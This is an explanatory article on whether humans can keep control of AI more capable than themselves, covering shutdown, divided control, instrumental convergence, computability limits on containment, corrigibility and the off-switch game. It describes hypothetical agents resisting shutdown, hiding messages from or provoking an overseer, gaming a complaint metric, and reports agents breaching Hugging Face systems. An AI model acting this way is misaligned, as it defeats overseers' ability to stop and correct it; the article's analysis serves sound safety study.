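# Can humans control AI that surpasses them? Shutdown, lasting effects and the division of control among many actors

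## What it means to control an AI system

Controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means getting it to do what people intend, keeping it within limits, and stopping it when something goes wrong. Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and governments all work on this problem. For most of the history of computing it looked small, because a program did one narrow job and its operator could stop it. AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own, and in some fields they work better or faster than the people who are supposed to check them. People disagree about whether humans can keep control of systems more capable than themselves, partly because they use the word "control" to mean several different things.

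An invented case helps to separate them. A company that sells scheduling software to dentists finds a fault in its billing. On Monday morning it sets an AI system to work on the fault, with permission to change the company's code and write to customers. By evening the system has altered sixty files and sent nine hundred messages. An engineer who is uneasy about some of the messages switches the system off, and it stops at once.

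The engineer has used the power of stopping, which is ending the system's operation. During the day she also had the power of steering, which is changing what a system does. At noon she told it to leave the tax calculations alone, and it did. She may lack the power of reversing, which is undoing what the system has done. She can easily restore the old code, since programmers keep earlier versions of their files. But the messages have already reached nine hundred inboxes. Some dentists have read that the company owes them a refund, and a few have already taken it off their next payment. Restoring the old code might even make matters worse, if the afternoon's invoices went out in a format that it cannot read.

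Having one of these powers does not guarantee the others. A hospital may be able to adjust a system that it cannot safely stop. A firm that restores its database from a backup every night can undo the day's damage even if it has no way to prevent more.

### What there is to switch off

The core of such a system is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, starts with more or less random weights and has computers adjust them repeatedly until the program does well at predicting text, and then at whatever further tasks the developer rewards. The result is a set of files that people can copy like any others, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

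Computing power is harder to obtain than a copy of a model. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, run on specialised chips in data centres, and a few countries hold most of the capacity. The United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to a United Nations report quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. Most customers of a frontier developer never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to a data centre, so the developer can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights have been published, and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it.

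An agent is a model with tools attached. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) describes agents as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot responds to questions and instructions. An agent runs in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a description of the task, and the model produces a command, such as opening a file or sending an email. The software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. This can go on for hundreds of rounds with little human direction. The agent's reach depends on the passwords and permissions it gets from its deployer, the organisation that puts it to use.

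The dental software company is a deployer, and its engineer ended one run of that loop. The weights are still in the developer's data centre, and other companies are still running the same model. She could instead have cancelled the agent's passwords, which would have shut it out of the code and the email even if the loop had kept going. The developer could have closed the company's account. The data centre's operator could have cut the power, which would also have stopped many unrelated services. People call any of these a "kill switch", but the phrase means little unless they add what the switch would halt. The switches also belong to different organisations, so even for this fairly ordinary agent, the power to steer or stop it is spread over several actors, an arrangement called divided control.

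### Losing control of a machine, losing control of a goal

By the definition that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), people have lost control of an AI system if it acts autonomously and "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The UN General Assembly established the Panel, a body of 40 experts, in 2025. The Panel was writing about agents under evaluation at OpenAI that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, in the summer of 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, named three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. By this definition, the dental software company never lost control of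 its agent, which took direction at noon and stopped in the evening.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from people rather than the machine. It defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then to attain them reliably, provided that the goals would not have come about anyway. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner does not control the draw, because buying a ticket is not a reliable way to win. The paper writes this as a function f(g, s) of a goal g and a system s for pursuing it, with the value "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. Someone is in control of the goal g if she has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. The system might be a thermostat, a fleet of lorries or an AI agent. Someone can control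 one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. The dental software company, for example, wanted correct bills and customers who believed them, and it may have kept control of the bills but lost control, for a week or two, of whether customers believed them.

The choice of definition also affects which people are considered. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Tech Policy Press objected that a definition in the Panel's earlier report focuses on what a system can do and neglects who set it up to do so. The September wording is open to a similar complaint, because it contrasts "humans" with a system and doesn't mention the company that gave the system the passwords. Bengio's third condition partly answers this, since somebody built the environment that allowed it.

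The drawback of the wider definition is its breadth. It also covers a driver who skids on a wet road and a parliament in deadlock. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control as they define them have existed for a long time, and that AI can cause them while far short of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all kinds of intellectual work. For the machine alone, the Panel's wording is more precise, because one can test it by giving an order and watching what happens. But that test does not show whether obedience was enough, which can be judged only against the goals.

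### Four conditions of control

Chin and colleagues hold that control requires four things, one of which is the ability to set and change goals. They describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic while driving to the airport. She can take another road, book a later flight or turn round and go tomorrow, each time giving up a smaller goal to save a larger one. If she insists on the original road, she misses the flight and loses the holiday. An organisation can lose the ability to change goals when it has spent so much on an AI system built for one purpose that it no longer feels able to change that purpose.

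Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. A lorry driver's loop can fail at any point. The low sun may blind him, he may be too drunk to act on what he sees, or his brake may be broken. The engineer had a good loop in the morning, when she read every message before it went out. If by mid-afternoon she was instead reading summaries that the agent wrote, her sensing would depend on the agent she was meant to control.

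A loop is of little use unless it has enough different responses to what may happen. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. A heating system falls short of this requirement when keeping the house warm in a blizzard takes more heat than it can produce, or when its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. It also falls short if it can produce enough heat but its owner has set it never to run at full strength. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system can do from what it will do.

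The law can be stated numerically. Suppose there are D possible disturbances, the controller has R possible responses, and under any one response different disturbances lead to different results. Then at most R disturbances can lead to the same result, one for each response, so there will be at least D/R different results across all the disturbances, however she chooses her responses. With twenty disturbances and four responses, there will be at least five different results. To get the same result every time, she needs at least twenty responses.

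A stop button is an exception to this arithmetic, because the assumption about different results does not hold for it. If it works, that run does nothing more, whatever the agent was about to do. One response deals with every disturbance still to come, which helps to explain why people place such hopes in switches, even for systems they do not understand. Reversing what the agent has done takes more than one response, because the altered files, the messages and the refunds are disturbances that have already happened, and a remedy for one kind does nothing for another.

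The remaining condition applies whenever a controller works through others. Their goals must serve the larger goal well enough at the points where the two meet. A driver's wish to learn the guitar does not matter to the delivery company that employs him. But if the company pays him a bonus for every parcel he scans at the right address, he could scan the parcels and keep them, and the company's delivery figures would still look excellent. Similarly, an AI agent instructed to reduce the number of open billing complaints could mark them closed without resolving them.

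Making a system more capable does not fix this sort of failure. The UN Panel's brief, quoted by Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes it from ordinary error. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge improves as it becomes more competent, but one whose actions serve a conflicting goal may only get better at reaching that goal. The controller also cannot simply forbid every doubtful action, because variety and alignment often conflict, as Chin and colleagues point out. For example, a driver who may choose his own route copes better with a closed road but also has more opportunity to steal the van.

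Nobody meets all four conditions perfectly, so control is a matter of degree. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. The conditions are harder to apply where control is divided. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, lists systems with no single controller among the cases it has not yet fully addressed. Sensing is one of the first conditions to weaken, because each actor sees only its own part of the system. The UN Panel notes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that a failure may spread from one company or country to another, and that each of them sees too few incidents to spot every pattern by itself.

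### When the machine and the outcome part company

People can lose control of a machine and still get what they wanted from it. If a lorry skids off the road, the delivery company sends another and the parcels arrive. Chin and colleagues make the same point with the *Titanic*. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, and the iceberg opened five, but with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation the passengers would probably still have reached New York, though late. If the billing agent had ignored the engineer until its passwords expired at midnight, the company would have lost control in the Panel's sense. With good backups and a day of phoning its customers, it might still have kept most of what it cared about.

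This reassurance depends on having a spare lorry that is unaffected by whatever went wrong with the first. If an earthquake disables most of the fleet, there is no spare to send. A company that dismissed its billing staff because the agent did their work is in much the same position, even without a disaster, because it has no staff to take over if the agent stops.

Conversely, people can lose control even when every AI system obeys. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence that people made with AI. Each system may have done exactly what its user asked and stopped when the user closed the window. Even though no AI has gained control of anything, the court has lost control over its own goal of establishing the facts in reasonable time, because it receives more material than it can examine.

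### Where AI already surpasses people

How far AI has passed the people who oversee it depends on the task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, recorded gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. It also found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Both results were well out of date by the autumn. According to *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, in The Straits Times, the UN Panel's July 2026 report found expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science, and task complexity that was doubling every four to seven months. In February, leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors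 in long pieces of work, though some of those gaps may have narrowed since. These systems are not superintelligent, but oversight becomes difficult well before that point. For example, an engineer who cannot read sixty altered files in an evening is already supervising a system that outpaces her at that task.

### Four views and four questions

There are four main views on whether humans can keep control of AI more capable than themselves. Some people think they cannot do so by any method. Others think designers can build control into the machine by giving it corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. A third group expects laws, inspectors and company rules to control AI as they have controlled other dangerous technologies. A fourth expects people to give control away step by step, with a sensible reason for each step, without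 AI ever seizing it.

These views differ on four questions of fact. Do capable AI systems resist being stopped? What effects remain after someone switches a system off? Who can order a shutdown, given that a working switch is useless if nobody is allowed to press it in time? Does dividing control among many actors guard against any one actor's errors, or does it leave nobody able to act?

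## The view that AI more capable than humans cannot be kept under control

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, gave an early form of this view when chess programs still played like fair amateurs. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected the popular belief that machines must always remain under their makers' control. A draughts program of the time could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried that they would do so too late to control it, just as a driver with working brakes still hits the wall if he reacts too slowly.

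Wiener compared the operators of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of his body's position. The operators may have a working switch but not know when to use it. In Wiener's example, a factory programmed for maximum output makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have intervened at any time during those months, but he lacked the information to know that he should.

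Wiener saw a contradiction in wanting a servant who is both highly intelligent and completely obedient. He supposed that in ancient times a clever Greek slave must often have directed his less intelligent Roman master. Still, he did not think control impossible, since he wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares humans' position to that of gorillas in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves. He thinks a different way of designing AI could solve it.

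Others are less hopeful. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the strongest claim. His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that people can never fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, limits its claim to present methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, but holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, warned against declaring the problem insoluble, because that is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of. He explained that when he himself called something impossible, he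 meant only that he could see no way to do it.

According to Business Today, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told CNN in September 2026 that he did not think kill switches would work in the long run. He said a superintelligent system could persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it. This problem affects any switch that needs a person's decision, whether it would halt one agent or a whole data centre. A device that cuts the power automatically at a preset sign of trouble would avoid it, unless the system persuaded somebody to remove the device.

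### Why a capable system might work against its overseers

Wiener's machines are dangerous because they are fast and literal-minded. They do not resist anyone. A later argument gives a reason why a capable machine might. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It assumes that developers will build systems that plan towards goals far better than people do, and it can be put in three premises:

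1. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains resources, such as money, computing power and influence.
2. A system that plans better than its overseers can foresee what they will do to stop it.
3. One failure may be final, because a system that has escaped human control can prevent a second attempt.

If all this is true, people who switch on such a system with a slightly wrong goal may lose control of it for good.

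MIRI uses Go to defend the opening assumption. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Go is a poor guide to how soon AI will surpass people elsewhere, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most human affairs lack. But it is some evidence against the idea that progress naturally stops at the human level.

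A machine can have a reason to stay on without fearing death. Suppose that the dental software company's billing agent has only one goal, to close every open complaint. Let *p* be its chance of success if it keeps running, and *q* its chance if someone switches it off. An agent that plans only for this goal will favour whatever keeps it running as long as *p* is greater than *q*, and *q* is normally close to zero. The same comparison applies if the goal is to cure malaria or to make paper clips. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

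The exceptions include a system whose goal is to be switched off and one that has a task ending at noon and gives no weight to anything later, so has no reason to stay on after that. "Almost any" refers to the whole range of possible goals, but developers do not pick goals at random from that range. They choose which behaviour to reward, and they can reward a system for accepting shutdown. MIRI answers that superintelligent systems are very likely to end up with the wrong goals anyway. The problem of corrigibility is whether developers can reliably produce the exceptions.

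*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises Bostrom's division of the possible countermeasures into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by confining it, running it on poor hardware or setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes the goals it pursues. Bostrom imagined how each could fail. A system that works for a reward may calculate that people will not give it the reward. One whose goal is to maximise happiness may destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts instead. Complete isolation is safer but makes the system useless, and any channel of communication gives it some influence over the person at the other end. Yampolskiy once suggested allowing it only yes-or-no answers.

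Still, a better planner doesn't win from every position. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player. People begin with large advantages over any AI system, because they own the chips, pay for the electricity and decide what the system sees. The argument holds only if these advantages are too small or people give them up, and superior planning doesn't by itself establish either.

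Yampolskiy particularly stresses that failure would be final, because people can recover from an ordinary computer security breach but not from extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into numbered premises, describes how he compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that people would have to write the most complex software ever created without a single bug, and keep it that way for a hundred years or more.

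If the chance of a fatal failure stays at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100). To have a 99% chance, people would need to keep the yearly risk at about 0.01%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total over all future years stays below 2%. So the argument also needs a reason why people would not get better at control quickly enough. Yampolskiy's reason is that the systems keep changing too, so people would be learning to control something more capable each year.

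This view depends mostly on the premise that a superintelligent system would try to stay on. Without that premise, the system might be able to outwit its overseers but would have no particular reason to. Fatal accidents could still happen, but they would be the kind Wiener described, in which people can stop the machine if they notice in time.

### What the halting problem proves

Alfonseca and colleagues try to reach a similar conclusion from mathematics, without assuming anything about a system's goals. They start from a question that Alan Turing answered in 1936: could a program always predict correctly whether any other program, given its input, will eventually stop or run for ever? Running the other program cannot always settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

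Turing proved that no such predictor can exist. If one did, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program, which reads the text of any program and uses the predictor to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. The contrary program then runs for ever if the predictor predicts that the other program would stop, and stops if it predicts that the other program would run for ever. When the contrary program receives its own text, it does the opposite of what the predictor predicts for it, so the predictor is wrong.

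Alfonseca and colleagues turn this result into one about harm:

1. Suppose that there is a checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and correctly answers whether program R will harm people when it receives input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I for which someone wants to know whether T will stop.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I without any contact with the outside world and then, if T stops, carries out an instruction that harms people.
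4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it does not.
5. The checker's answer about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops. Since T and I could be any program and any input, the checker would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that nothing can. So the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no single procedure can decide in finite time, for every possible program and input, whether the program will cause harm. To apply this result to superintelligence, they assume that such a system could run any program that a computer can run and would have at least one harmful action available. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it, where containing it means blocking every harmful run and allowing all the others.

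The Max Planck Society's press release on their paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, has a title that goes much further than the proof. The proof doesn't depend on superintelligence. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use smartphones every day without a formal guarantee that no app will start a nuclear war. Control also doesn't always require prediction, since an engineer can switch off a program without knowing whether it would ever finish. A checker that refused every program would be useless in practice, but it would let no harm through. The theorem therefore rules out only a checker that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one.

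Alfonseca and colleagues also draw on a more general theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. They infer that people may not even be able to tell when superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of Rice's theorem. He finds that the theorem does not necessarily make it impossible to decide whether a machine is intelligent, contained or moral.

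*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run programs written by an AI assistant, under the rule that they must never perform some forbidden action. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program, because no finite record settles what a program will never do. One example program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute since the eighteenth century. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps, and it did not perform the forbidden action.

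A time limit removes the impossibility in principle, since the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend almost the whole limit on some programs.

He also measured how often the difficulty arises. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every one of them. He then wrote programs designed to defeat particular checkers. Like Turing's contrary program, each ran the checker on itself and did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The one checker that simulated the program for the full time limit was always right, and the seven faster ones failed every time. Random programs are a poor model of an AI system's code, so the figure of 128 steps means little. The more important finding is that a test rarely misses violations in ordinary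 programs, but programs written to get past the test can always do so. An AI system would write such programs if it had a reason to work against its overseers. The mathematical argument therefore depends on the strategic one, whose premise about staying on was meant to provide that reason.

### Programs that people can check

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers never need to judge every possible program. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a programmer can know exactly what a program does if it prints one sentence and stops. Engineers can also write larger programs in a form that makes them easier to check.

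There are two ways to use this freedom. A gatekeeper can accept only programs it can check and refuse the rest, even though some of them are safe. Part of the Linux operating system already screens small extensions to its core this way. Alternatively, designers can build a system from parts they have already proved safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends this and adds a requirement that the system always halt. A single pass through a typical neural network meets the requirement because it is a fixed amount of arithmetic. Putting the network in an agent's loop can break the guarantee, because the loop may never end, but a limit on the number of rounds restores it.

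A system that can be checked in principle may still be impractical to check. If its input is L bits long, there are 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs to test. A 125-character message takes up about 1,000 bits, and 2<sup>1000</sup> is roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that examines each output as it appears and replaces any bad one with a harmless dummy output. This works if someone can write a filter that recognises bad outputs. The proofs treat harm as a single labelled instruction, but a harmful output from the billing agent might be a polite, grammatical email promising a refund that nobody owes.

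Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify simple programs, such as a noughts-and-crosses player whose code never changes, but he says these are not the programs that matter. He argues that AI systems keep learning and improving, interact with the world and will eventually modify themselves, so people will have to face the hardest case whether or not they have solved the easy ones. Alfonseca and colleagues argue similarly that people want superintelligent machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that a program restricted enough to verify could not do so.

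The most recent version of this reply, Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), concerns change over time. He accepts that people might verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system will still be safe after it next changes itself. A safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing in any important way, and he regards such a system as no longer general. He also thinks people cannot hand the checking to a second AI, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be general too and would need its own supervisor.

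The reply is largely right about what developers build. An agent that writes and runs code can use a general-purpose language, and nobody assembled a frontier model's weights from proven parts. But developers chose to build systems this way, mostly because unrestricted systems are more useful. CSER argues that even a system better than people at every task they routinely face would not need to run arbitrary programs. A developer could also freeze a system between checks, though it would then improve more slowly.

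The argument about the chain of supervisors also has a weakness, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If a program comes with a proof that it is safe, a simple checker can examine the proof without being as intelligent as whatever wrote the program. Pérez-Acle lists this technique, called proof-carrying code, among the guarantees that his theorem does not rule out. It works for properties that people can state exactly, such as "never sends an email without the engineer's approval", but no one has yet stated "never harms anyone" exactly. So restricted designs can give people firm guarantees about particular actions, but people still have to judge the consequences by other means.

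### Whether full control is the right standard

Yampolskiy also makes an argument that does not depend on computation. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, he compares four kinds of control over a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as a passenger orders it to, even in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from some exercise. Yampolskiy concludes that people must give up either safety or control, because a car that always obeys them will carry out their mistakes unless it is allowed to overrule them.

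There is a trade-off, but the intermediate options look better than he allows. A passenger whose car stops on the hard shoulder instead of in the fast lane has lost very little control over anything she cares about. Under the wider definition of control that Chin and colleagues use, she may even have gained some, because she reliably gets what she was trying to achieve.

He also offers the paradox that a perfectly obedient AI cannot obey the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. This shows that no system can carry out every order. The same is true of human employees, and it doesn't cause employers to lose control of their companies. An order to stop contains no such contradiction, so the paradox doesn't show that an AI might fail to carry it out.

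Both arguments require full control, which people do not have over one another. Manuel Alfonseca, the lead author of the computability paper, made this comparison when discussing AI as intelligent as a person, asking, "Is it possible to control a human being in all circumstances?" (Yuan, 2021). It is not, and societies manage with control that is good enough most of the time. Yampolskiy answers that there is no partial safety when the possible harm is extinction. He is right that such a system would need better control than that. But this means the risk must be very low, and failing to prove that a risk is zero does not prove that it is high. People also fly aircraft without proof that they will never crash, though a crash kills only the people near it.

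### Humans and gorillas

Russell's comparison is persuasive because gorillas really did come to depend on a more intelligent species. But gorillas had no part in making humans, whereas AI developers can choose a model's training data and rewards, test copies of it in thousands of situations before release, and control the computing power it needs to run. They can also read every one of its weights. CSER draws the same contrast between AI and people in general, whose behaviour is hard to anticipate partly because nobody designed them to be predictable.

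Each of these advantages is smaller than it sounds. Developers do not write the weights by hand, and someone could read a billion of them without knowing what the model will do. Wiener saw the beginnings of this in 1960, when he wrote that such programming leaves the designer without an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but too complex for anyone to predict in practice. Still, the advantages exist, and a comparison that omits them cannot show that people will share the gorillas' fate.

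The history of gorillas also fits the strategic argument less well. Humans harmed gorillas by clearing forests for farms and hunting for meat, not by setting out to disable them so that they could not interfere. That is closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to a planner defeating its overseers. Intelligence was also not enough by itself. People had brains of roughly modern size for a few hundred thousand years before large populations, guns and a worldwide market for timber and minerals put gorillas in danger of extinction. AI systems would need something equivalent to guns and markets, and at present they get most of their money, machines and permissions from people.

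## The view that AI can be designed to accept shutdown and correction

Developers influence the goals that might give a system a reason to stay on, so some researchers hope to build capable systems that have no such reason. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion of corrigibility in *Corrigibility* (2015). The idea comes partly from people who expect superintelligence to be very dangerous, including Yudkowsky, one of the paper's co-authors.

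A corrigible system, in their sense, would accept correction without resistance or manipulation, and would preferably help its programmers alter it or turn it off. It would repair any broken safety measure or tell somebody about it, and any new system it built would also be corrigible. An ordinary program needs none of this, because the problem arises only when a system can plan well enough to disable its shutdown button or talk people out of pressing it.

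### Why a reward for shutting down is not enough

The obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down on request. Soares and colleagues examined this in a small mathematical model. An agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It always chooses the action with the highest expected score, and the programmers decide how many points a shutdown is worth.

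Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose the dental software company's billing agent expects 10 points for an evening of uninterrupted work, and *r* points for shutting down after the engineer presses the button. If the agent does nothing to influence her, the chance that she presses it is 50%. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by hiding a worrying message from her, or raise it to 90% by sending customers an outrageous one. Either trick takes time, which lowers the value of the evening's work to 9 points.

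| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the engineer alone | 50% | 5 + 0.5*r* |
| Hides a message | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1*r* |
| Provokes her | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9*r* |

The agent scores best by hiding the message if *r* is below 7.75 and by provoking the engineer if *r* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such tricks always limit *r* in this way. The safe range depends on how many points the agent loses by using the tricks. If it loses only a tenth of a point, *r* has to lie between about 9.8 and 10.0, so developers have less room for error with a system that is better at manipulation. The right value also changes during the evening. If the agent finds a faster way to close complaints, its work may be worth 15 points, and a reward of 10 for shutting down is then too low.

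Rewarding shutdown too much may be more dangerous than rewarding it too little, because a system that cannot reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to make somebody press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) still defends giving a system the goal of being shut down, because such a system would switch itself off if it learned how to escape human control. The paper treats manipulation as a less serious danger than Soares and colleagues do. But a system that can reach its button will press it before doing any work, so a deployer has to keep the button out of reach, which again gives the system a reason to provoke people into pressing it.

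Stuart Armstrong of Oxford proposed a more careful method, which adjusts the reward as the agent works. If the engineer presses the button, the agent receives exactly the score it would have expected if she had not. Soares and colleagues prove that, in their version of this method, the agent shuts down after a press and will not give up any work to make a press more or less likely.

Because the adjustment compensates the agent for anything it would lose in a shutdown, the agent will not give up any work to keep the button effective. Suppose the agent writes a helper program to send invoices, and making the helper obey the button would take an extra minute. The agent would not take that minute, so the engineer could press the button and stop the agent while the helper went on sending invoices.

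The method also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button, and gives it a reason to get itself shut down after any bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score without a press would be 10, and the adjustment would give it 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm.

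Soares and colleagues also doubted that programmers could easily define a shutdown. A system halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling the machinery, but taking the building down first could keep the system running for days. They found no method that met all their requirements, and wondered whether researchers would have to stop treating AI systems as maximisers of a score.

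### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot is still a maximiser, but its goal is to do what a person wants, and it doesn't know exactly what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot learns something about its goal.

The robot moves first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off has a value of 0.

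Suppose the billing agent is considering refunding every customer who complained. It believes the refunds would be worth +10 to the company with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she allows the refunds only if they are good for the company.

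The agent therefore does best by leaving the switch alone, even without an instinct to obey, because her decision contains information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this game never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

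Real overseers make mistakes. If the engineer errs with the same probability *e* whether the refunds are good or bad, deferring is worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20), or 8 − 12*e*. This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If *e* is one half, her decisions are no better than chance and deferring is worth only 2, so the agent would have no reason to keep the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is

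Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions closely follow the action's real value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if her interruptions were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

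### When the machine knows more than its overseer

If the agent knows that the refunds are worth +10, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge, because acting and deferring are both worth 10. If the judge errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), so the agent does better to act without deferring even if the judge makes only one mistake in a thousand.

The agent's reason to defer weakens gradually as it becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that the refunds are good, it will defer only to someone who errs less than about 9.5% of the time. If it is 99% sure, that limit falls to about 2%. A more capable machine has less reason to defer because it may be surer of its judgement and because its overseer, who follows less of what it is doing, may make more mistakes.

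A machine should sometimes act without giving a person the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But a machine with mistaken beliefs can be just as confident and make the same calculation, so the off-switch game offers no protection against it.

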